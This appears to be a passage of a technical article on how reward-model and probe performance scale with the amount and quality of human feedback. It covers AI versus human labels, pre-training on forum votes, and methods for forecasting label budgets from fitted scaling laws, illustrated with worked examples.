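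Labels from AI models cost less than a cent each, so a team could buy more than 130 for the price of one human comparison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests that a larger number of labels does not by itself make up for lower quality. It used preference pairs from public datasets, many of which already had labels from language models. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the initial reward model. But an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

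The researchers then compared ways of checking the pairs. When only language models checked them, the average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance. When people checked the pairs, the average score ended 2.3 points above the starting reward model's.

A second experiment suggests that much of the human advantage came from information and tools. All three versions started from a reward model with an average score of 71.0.

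| What the annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| Also detailed rules, search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 points |

The annotators in each row labelled a different set of pairs. Before the experiment, reward models trained on these sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real. Annotators who only read two answers and chose one, as in many human comparisons, may have added little more than language models did. The full rules required annotators to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run code to test it. They made the final decision themselves but relied on AI to reach it.

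Human labels can also make AI labels better. Before a language model judged a new pair, the researchers showed it similar pairs that people had already judged, which raised the score by 0.9 points compared with plain AI labelling. They also used human labels to decide which pairs to send to the language models. For each pair that people had judged, they retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs. If the current reward model gave the human choice a probability p above one half, the number was

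k = 8 (1 − p), rounded up

The method retrieved one pair at p = 0.9, four at p = 0.6, and all eight if the reward model had picked the wrong answer. Extra AI labels therefore went to the areas where the reward model was weakest.

These experiments covered only the first of eight rounds of checking and used the language models available by mid-2025. Newer models may be better judges, particularly if they can search the web and run code. Several of the benchmarks test whether an answer is correct, so they may favour careful fact-checking more than a test of taste would. AI labels can do well on some tests, as UltraFeedback's did on RewardBench's chat questions.

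### Training on forum votes first

A reward model can also learn from free preference data before it is trained on paid comparisons. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called this preference model pre-training. They placed it between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on human comparisons, and used public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia data paired vandalized text with the better version that editors had restored. This stage reduced the number of comparisons needed and often improved final performance.

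According to *WorldPM*, they had only about 5,000 human comparisons for fine-tuning. *WorldPM* repeated the idea on a larger scale. The Qwen team trained reward models on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange votes, then fine-tuned them on three smaller datasets. The table shows style-adjusted accuracies for 72-billion-parameter models fine-tuned without and with the Stack Exchange stage.

| Fine-tuning data | Predicting Arena votes | Choosing correct mathematics | Spotting planted flaws |
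|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 64.8% → 66.7% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 83.1% → 89.8% |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 65.1% → 66.9% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 87.3% → 88.1% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 68.1% → 68.9% | 79.4% → 83.0% | 87.9% → 87.5% |

*WorldPM* describes all three as human preference datasets, but HelpSteer2 is the only one that trained annotators labelled in full, and a model labelled UltraFeedback. The first row is therefore the clearest evidence about saving human labels. At the early experiments' rate of one to two points per doubling, matching the 1.9-point gain on Arena votes would take one or two doublings of the data, or 7,000 to 21,000 extra comparisons, which would cost $9,000 to $27,000.

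The gain on Arena votes was only 0.8 points with 800,000 pairs, but forum training may still have saved as large a share of the labels as it did on the smaller datasets. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.25, saving the same share throughout this range would shrink a 1.9-point gain to about 0.6 points. The three datasets differ too much to show whether the share was constant.

Forum training did not help everywhere. On a harmlessness test, it raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score by 0.9 points after fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 but lowered it by 1.1 points with UltraFeedback and 0.5 points with RLHFlow. The 7-billion-parameter model generally gained less on tests with known answers.

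Some of the improvement carried over to the policy. When the Qwen team used its own preference data and then trained a policy with reinforcement learning, forum training raised scores on five internal tests by 1.1 points (open questions) to 7.9 points (code). The policy's Arena-Hard score rose from 91.1 to 93.1.

### A larger base model in place of labels

A larger pretrained model often needs fewer labels because it has already learned more of what the task requires. Mallen and Belrose found that 256 good labels were enough to elicit most of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's knowledge about a set of exam questions, while even 1,024 did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter version.

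Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, expressed this trade-off as a formula. A safety probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to detect, for example, a false statement or a harmful request. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models, using between 32 and 1 million labels. They measured error as the probability that a probe ranks a random harmless example above a random harmful one (or a true statement above a false one), so random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

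With plenty of labels, the error reaches a floor that depends on the number of parameters N, in billions:

E(N) = A N^(−α)

With D labels, the error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

The last fraction is the share of the gap between guessing and the floor that the probe has not yet closed. It equals one half when D = B/√N, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to get halfway. The larger model also has a lower floor. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the halfway point was 8,200 labels for a Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters and 240 labels for one with 72 billion.

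Solving for D gives the number of labels needed to reach a target error L*:

D = B (0.5 − L*) / (√N × (L* − E(N)))

For one type of probe, which detects false statements in Qwen2.5 models, they found A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. The table uses these values and a target error of 0.13.

| Parameters | Floor | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.17 | No number is enough |
| 3 billion | 0.12 | 60,000 |
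| 7 billion | 0.10 | 15,000 |
| 14 billion | 0.08 | 7,300 |
| 32 billion | 0.07 | 3,700 |
| 72 billion | 0.06 | 2,100 |

Wu and Wei predicted that a 14-billion-parameter model would need about half as many labels as a 7-billion-parameter one, 7,230 instead of 14,900. They used only results from models of up to 7 billion parameters, with at most 10,000 labels each. Their measure of cost, parameters times labels, approximates computation and was only slightly lower for the larger model. If people supplied the labels at $1.30 each, the larger model would also save about $10,000 in labour.

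The label counts in the table are rough, because the formula's predictions differ from the measured errors by about 0.03 on average, as much as the gap between the target and the 7-billion-parameter model's floor. Predictions of whether a larger model or more labels would be cheaper are somewhat more reliable. In 45 cases where one option cost at least twice as much as the other, the fitted laws correctly predicted the cheaper one 73% of the time.

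People supplied few of these labels. For true and false statements, Wu and Wei took facts from a public database and swapped in wrong answers. For harmful requests, Claude rewrote examples from public datasets and wrote a harmless version of each, and two other datasets reused those pairs. Only the dataset on policy violations included votes by human annotators, along with labels from other sources. The model-size law fit that dataset's results least well, and Wu and Wei suggest that noisier labels may be the reason.

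## How is a law fitted, and how far ahead does it predict?

A team can fit a scaling law to subsets of the feedback it already has, and the law often predicts performance fairly well at a few times the size of the largest subset. The number of labels needed to reach a target is harder to predict, because a small error in predicted performance becomes a large error in the number of labels. In one test on labelled images, power laws fitted to a tenth of the data underestimated the number of labels needed by about half at some targets.

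### From a pilot collection to a forecast

Suppose a team has 20,000 comparisons and wants to know how many it needs for a reward-model accuracy of 70%. It can make a forecast in seven steps:

1. Set aside a test set that shares no prompts with the training data, and use it for every model.
2. Draw random subsets whose sizes grow by a constant factor, such as 1,250, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000, so that each subset contains the smaller ones.
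3. At each size, tune the training settings and train a model to the end.
4. Repeat the training with several random seeds.
5. Fit several formulas to the smaller sizes only.
6. Check the predictions against the largest sizes, drop the formulas that miss badly, and refit the others to all the results.
7. Solve each remaining formula for the target and report the range of answers.

Random sampling keeps the mix of examples the same at every size. If the team used the first 5,000 comparisons and then the first 10,000, the curve would also reflect changes in the annotators, the instructions and the model that wrote the answers. When several comparisons come from one conversation, the team should sample whole conversations. With four comparisons per conversation, a random quarter of the comparisons would come from about 68% of the conversations. Small subsets would be more varied than a real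 collection of that size, and the curve would look too flat.

Because the subsets are nested, a difference in results between two sizes reflects the added examples more than random variation from drawing a new sample. But every subset contains the smallest one, so anything unusual about it can affect all the results, and it helps to draw the whole sequence more than once. Increasing the size by a constant factor spaces the sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale. If ten sizes were instead equally spaced from 1,000 to 10,000, six would fall between 5,000 and 10,000, within a single doubling.

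Training settings that suit 20,000 examples may not suit 1,250, and even a small increase in loss from poor tuning can change the fitted exponent a lot. O'Neill and colleagues fitted scaling laws for model size using one default learning rate for full fine-tuning. On average, the default raised the loss by only about 0.005 compared with the best rate for each model. Yet on their customer-support task, switching to the best rates changed the exponent from 0.51 to 0.33, which means that halving the removable error takes a model about eight times as large instead of about four.

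It would take less compute to train once on all the data and record accuracy along the way, as Bai and colleagues did. For pretraining, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) reports that using such intermediate checkpoints greatly improves the fit. They are less suitable for estimating how many labels are needed, because they come from unfinished runs.

Repeated runs show how much of the difference between results is due to chance. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), a study of insurance pricing, trained every model five times and averaged the predictions. Without repeats, one unusually good run at the largest size can change the slope of the whole fitted curve.

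### A worked forecast

In this example, a team's reward model is 64% accurate with 10,000 comparisons and 65.8% accurate with 20,000. Nakano and colleagues measured this gain of 1.8 percentage points per doubling for WebGPT's reward models, but the other numbers are invented.

One candidate formula adds 1.8 points for every doubling:

accuracy(n) = 64 + 1.8 log₂(n / 10,000)

Getting from 64% to 70% takes 6 / 1.8, or 3.3, doublings, for a total of about 100,000 comparisons. Reaching 72% takes about 220,000.

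The other candidate is a power law that approaches a ceiling of 73%. The gap to the ceiling was 9 points at 10,000 comparisons and 7.2 at 20,000, so each doubling multiplies it by 0.8. The exponent is −log₂ 0.8, or 0.322:

accuracy(n) = 73 − 9 (n / 10,000)^(−0.322)

Reaching 70% means shrinking the gap from 9 points to 3, which takes about 30 times the original 10,000 comparisons (3^(1/0.322) ≈ 30). Reaching 72% means shrinking it to 1 point, which takes about 920 times the original number.

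The table adds two other ceilings. Costs are for the comparisons beyond the first 20,000, at $1.30 each.

| Formula | Comparisons for 70% | Extra cost | Comparisons for 72% | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gain per doubling | 100,000 | $105,000 | 220,000 | $257,000 |
| Power law, ceiling of 80% | 150,000 | $173,000 | 560,000 | $702,000 |
| Power law, ceiling of 75% | 210,000 | $251,000 | 1.5 million | $2.0 million |
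| Power law, ceiling of 73% | 300,000 | $368,000 | 9.2 million | $11.9 million |

All four curves pass exactly through both measurements, as would a power law with any other ceiling above 65.8%. The measurements therefore give no reason to prefer one row of the table, although the predicted amount of feedback needed to reach 72% differs by a factor of 46 between the first row and the last.

A third measurement at 40,000 comparisons would not easily distinguish the two formulas, because the fixed-gain formula predicts 67.6% there and the power law with a ceiling of 73% predicts 67.2%. To detect that difference at two standard errors, the team would need about 68,000 test comparisons, counting only the sampling error at that one size. At 80,000 comparisons, the predictions are 69.4% and 68.4%, and about 8,400 test comparisons would be enough. In every row of the table, reaching 70% requires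 more than 80,000 comparisons, so the team could buy 60,000 more for $78,000 and refit before deciding how many more to buy.

Measurement error widens the range further. Suppose the result at 10,000 is exact but the true accuracy at 20,000 could be anywhere from 65.5% to 66.1%. The fixed-gain formula then predicts that reaching 70% takes between 72,000 and 160,000 comparisons, and the power law with a ceiling of 73% predicts between 180,000 and 650,000. A fair estimate to give whoever pays for the labels would be between 70,000 and 650,000, with a note that a lower ceiling would raise the upper end.

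### Why a close fit is weak evidence

Published fits have the same problem. Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. With their smallest proxy, they obtained an R² of 0.992 for a formula in √log M and 0.990 for one in log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Yet the two formulas give estimates that differ by a factor of eight for how many comparisons it would take to repeat the gain seen in the experiment.

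R² measures the share of the variation in the results that a curve accounts for. Almost any curve that rises and gradually flattens will score well on results that do the same. If √log M were exactly right and the measurements had no noise, log M would still have an R² of about 0.998 on the ten dataset sizes in this experiment. The two formulas would then differ by only 0.002 in R², while noise and other misfit account for about 0.008 of the variation in the real results.

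Predicting results that were not used in the fit is a harder test. Suppose Aouad and colleagues had fitted both formulas to the proxies trained on up to 30,000 comparisons, and the two curves agreed at 600 and 30,000. Between those sizes, the curves would never differ by more than 3% of the total gain, and at 300,000 they would differ by 9%. That difference is still small, but it occurs at the larger sizes that a team wants to know about.

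A scaling law should be tested over the same proportional increase in data as the real forecast. A team that wants to go from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 should fit its formulas to subsets of at most 2,000 and check whether they predict the result at 20,000. The test may fail because performance hardly changes across very small datasets. The team would then have no evidence that it can forecast tenfold growth, and it would do better to plan one or two doublings at a time.

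The forecast also depends on the formula's constants, and quite different constants can fit the data almost equally well. A lower floor with a smaller exponent can look much like a higher floor with a larger exponent. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured the consequences for laws fitted to training runs of different sizes. On synthetic data, they found two fits with errors within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the range of the data, the two fits gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 75.

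They then examined four published sets of training runs. The standard method starts a local search from thousands of combinations of constants and keeps the best result. Other fits that matched the data at least as well gave computing requirements that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this spread arose because the search ended with a fitting error 2% to 180% above the lowest possible.

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose a search that cannot miss good fits within a chosen range of constants. It divides that range into boxes and calculates a lower bound on the fitting error in each. It discards every box that cannot contain a nearly optimal fit, splits the others and repeats. The remaining fits give a highest and a lowest forecast. The user decides how close to the best fit is close enough, so the range between these forecasts is not a confidence interval, and it covers only one formula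 at a time. It is still more informative than a single curve, which is all that most existing methods give, according to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025).

### Forecasts tested on labelled images

In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) tested the step that a budget depends on, which is estimating how much data a target requires. They used image datasets for classification, object detection and labelling the regions of driving scenes. For most datasets, they assumed they had only 10% of the data. They trained models on up to ten nested subsets of that 10% and fitted four formulas to the results: a power law, a logarithm, an arctangent and an algebraic root. They had also trained models on larger shares of each dataset, so they knew how much data each target actually required.

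Small errors in predicted accuracy led to large errors in the predicted amount of data. Reaching 67% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, took 900,000 images. Formulas fitted to 600,000 images predicted the accuracy at 900,000 with errors of 1% to 6%, but their estimates of the number of images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000. The accuracy curve is nearly flat at that size, so one point of accuracy corresponds to many images.

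The formula that best predicted accuracy could give the worst budget. With 10% of ImageNet, the arctangent was typically off by 3 points when predicting accuracy at larger dataset sizes, while the power law was off by 24. But for the 67% target, the arctangent led to a first purchase of about 4.5 million images, five times the number actually needed.

Lucas and colleagues then simulated collecting data in several rounds. In each round, the team collects the amount the formula gives, retrains the model, adds the new result to the fit and estimates again. They also tried a correction, aiming slightly above the real target. They set the margin to the smallest that would have met every target on CIFAR10, a small image dataset, and applied it to the other tasks.

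The table shows how much data the simulated team held when it relied on the power law, as a multiple of the amount it actually needed. Each figure is for the target with the lowest multiple, so a value below 1 means the team missed at least one target.

| Task | One round | Five rounds | One round, with correction | Five rounds, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying small images (CIFAR100) | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
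| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 0.43 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| Finding objects in photographs (VOC) | 1.08 | 1.10 | 6.42 | 2.03 |
| Finding objects in 3D (nuScenes) | 0.56 | 1.00 | 2.90 | 1.09 |
| Labelling street scenes (BDD100K) | 0.49 | 0.94 | 2.45 | 1.48 |
| Labelling an overhead view (nuScenes) | 0.58 | 0.94 | 24.58 | 1.07 |

With a single round and no correction, the power law underestimated the requirement on five of the six tasks. Five rounds without the correction brought the total close to the requirement, but usually just short of it. With five rounds and the correction, the simulated team met every target, and on four tasks the lowest total was no more than 9% above the requirement.

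The correction is risky when the team collects all its data in one round. In the worked forecast, aiming for 71% to be sure of 70% raises the estimate from 100,000 comparisons to 150,000 under the fixed-gain formula, and from 300,000 to 1.1 million under the power law with a ceiling of 73%. A margin that costs little on one curve can be extremely expensive on another, as it was for the overhead view. If the team collects in several rounds, it can stop as soon as it reaches the target.

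A team that can buy data only once could use the spread between different formulas' estimates as a rough interval for how much it needs. Lucas and colleagues took the largest and smallest estimates from eight formulas. In image classification, the true requirement lay between them more than 80% of the time. In 3D object detection, it did so 88% of the time when they started from 10% of the data, but the estimates ran from 0.56 to 31 times the requirement, a range too wide to set a budget.

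Collecting in rounds would suit human feedback because vendors already deliver it in batches. But Lucas and colleagues assumed that the model and the source of the data stay the same between rounds. Teams that collect comparisons of their latest model's answers change both, so results from early rounds may not lie on the same curve as later ones. A margin tuned on small images would probably not suit preference labels, but a developer with several past feedback collections could replay them in the same way to find a suitable margin.

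Forecasts made with human feedback have had narrower tests. The robot researchers tested a rule of thumb rather than a predicted score, and Zhang and colleagues checked their law for demonstrations only on a larger model. The thousandfold projection for exploration extends a curve much further than any of the simulated image purchases did.

### When the slope changes

All four formulas that Lucas and colleagues used assume that each extra example helps less than the one before. Some learning curves start flat and then improve suddenly, and a few get worse before they get better. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break, it is

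y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x / d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ f)

Here x is the amount of data, y is the error, a is the error floor, and d is the amount of data at which the slope changes. When x is far below d, the last bracket is close to 1, and the removable error falls with an exponent of c₀. When x is far above d, the bracket behaves like (x / d)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. If c₀ is zero and c₁ is positive, the curve is flat at first and then falls.

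Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones on tasks where the amount of pretraining data grew. It gave the most accurate extrapolation on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the next best formula came first on 14% and 10%. They also report accurate extrapolations for fine-tuning dataset size and for the helpfulness of Bai and colleagues' RLHF-trained models. The RLHF result is a single test, so it is weak evidence of how often such a forecast would succeed.

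A formula with one break has six constants, and each further break adds three, so fitting it takes more measurements than fitting a simple power law. With enough breaks, the formula could follow any smooth curve and could also fit the noise in the measurements. To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues suggest leaving the largest few sizes out of the fit and keeping the version that best predicts the results at those sizes.

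An arithmetic experiment by Caballero and colleagues shows that no formula can predict a sharp break from results that stop well before it. They trained small models to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 examples and more than 1,000 random seeds at each size. The error began to fall much faster at around 415 examples, but their formula predicted the rest of the curve only when the fit included results from at least 720. They then generated noiseless data from the fitted curve, as if they could average over infinitely many runs. The fit still needed sizes up to 415, almost exactly at the break.

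If a break is sharp, results from well below it can't be used to predict it. Human feedback can produce curves with such breaks, as it did for two of the models in Banerjee and colleagues' summarisation experiment. A team that sees a flat curve in its pilot can't tell from the curve alone whether the feedback is useless or there is still too little of it. The team could look for other evidence, for example by testing whether a stronger base model improves with the same few hundred comparisons.

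Breaks also affect which measurements to keep. After a sharp change of slope, results from much smaller sizes may not help predict the later part of the curve. Caballero and colleagues therefore allow dropping the smallest sizes, and use the same held-out check to decide how many to drop. The choice matters when performance dips before it improves, as Qwen-2.5-7B's did on summaries. If a team drops points only because they don't fit its preferred formula, the remaining fit will make the forecast look more reliable than it is.

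### How many sizes a fit needs

A power law with a floor has three constants, so fitting it to results at only three sizes leaves no data to check the fit. O'Neill and colleagues cite *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* for a safe minimum of about five sizes. That guidance comes from varying the size of language models rather than the size of feedback collections, and it assumes a steady trend without breaks.

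The seven-step procedure uses five subset sizes, from 1,250 to 20,000. The team holds out the largest, which leaves only four sizes to fit three constants. Growing the subsets by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2 would give nine sizes over the same range. The extra sizes take computing time but no new labels. Because the subsets overlap, though, nine of them provide less information than nine separate collections would.

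The number of points needed also depends on how much results vary between runs. Caballero and colleagues fitted published scores for seven sizes of GPT-3 and predicted those of an eighth, the largest. Seven points were enough for an accurate forecast on some tasks, but on many others the variation was so large that they judged a considerably larger number necessary. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* summarizes the literature and reports that, because of this variation, several small models can give a better estimate than one large model when computing time is limited. It also reports that estimates are usually most accurate when they come from models close in size to the one of interest, so a team has to balance repeats at small sizes against a few runs near the top of its range.

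### Task scores and learned predictors

A law may predict loss well and still fail to predict the score that a team cares about. In pretraining, loss often falls smoothly while scores on individual tasks rise, level off or even get worse. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues to support the view that no single family of formulas fits all these curves. The 2026 paper, which Lourie also co-wrote, replaces the formula with a neural network.

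The network takes as input a language model's accuracies so far in training, the amount of computation between them, and the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 pieces of text. It predicts a range of accuracies for a later point in training. Hu and colleagues trained it on 144 pretraining runs, each scored on 66 tasks, giving 9,504 accuracy curves. They tested it by giving it the first 20% of new runs and having it predict the rest.

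The network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual logistic formula, even though Hu and colleagues gave that formula the true future loss. The network's uncertainty estimates were also good, with its 80% intervals containing the true accuracy 77.6% of the time. A version that used only past accuracies beat the logistic formula on nine of ten standard benchmarks. Much of the advantage therefore came from learning the usual shape of accuracy curves.

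In the same comparison, a version of Caballero and colleagues' broken power law, also given the true future loss, had larger errors than the logistic formula on six of the ten benchmarks. Both formulas had errors about four times larger on unfamiliar families of models than on new runs of familiar ones. A more flexible formula can fit curves that a simpler one can't, but its constants may not carry over to a different model.

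Hu and colleagues studied pretraining, not human feedback. A similar predictor for feedback would need a large library of past data collections, and few developers are likely to have thousands of learning curves from annotators. An average error of two points would also be too large for many budgets. If each doubling of the comparisons adds 1.8 points, a two-point error means misjudging the number needed by a factor of about 2.2.

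### Accurate forecasts without one universal law

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026; not the *EgoScale* team) kept simple formulas but tested them far outside the fitted range. They trained agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, with rewards from the games and no human feedback. They fitted performance against computation over a hundredfold range, then trained agents with 10 and 100 times the computation of the largest run in the fit.

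They expressed performance as an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Every pair of agents played the same game levels separately, and the one with more points counted as the winner. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the win rates, the same model used to train reward models on human choices. In the fitted law, Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of computation, gaining 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase. An agent with a lead of that size wins about four games in five.

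| Game | Error in win rate, 10 times beyond the fit | Error in win rate, 100 times beyond the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 5.8 points too high | 11.3 points too high |
| Craftax | 6.4 points too low | 11.4 points too high |

These forecasts are good for such long extrapolations, but they are less reliable for setting budgets. At the longer distance, both agents scored about 80 Elo points below the prediction. By the fitted lines, they should have reached those scores with less than half the computation. If a law for human comparisons were wrong by the same proportion, a team that expected to reach its target with 100,000 comparisons would have to buy more than 200,000.

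When Zheng and colleagues fitted average game points instead of Elo scores, the forecasts were much worse, and in Craftax the formula did not match even the data used for the fit. Game points can jump when an agent discovers a new source of reward, while Elo depends only on who wins. This suggests that teams measuring win rates could easily check whether a Bradley–Terry score, log(w / (1 − w)), gives a better held-out forecast than the win rate w itself. The conversion removes the flattening that occurs only because a win rate cannot pass 100%.

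A smooth overall trend can also hide reversals. In Craftax, a larger model beat a smaller one at one level of computation, lost to it at three times that level, and won again at ten times. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents were giving up their skill at fighting enemies while learning to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. The smaller model could reuse its capacity for the new skill and trained on more gameplay for the same computation. They doubt that one scaling law can cover every reinforcement learning problem, because the curve depends on how a game rewards each skill.
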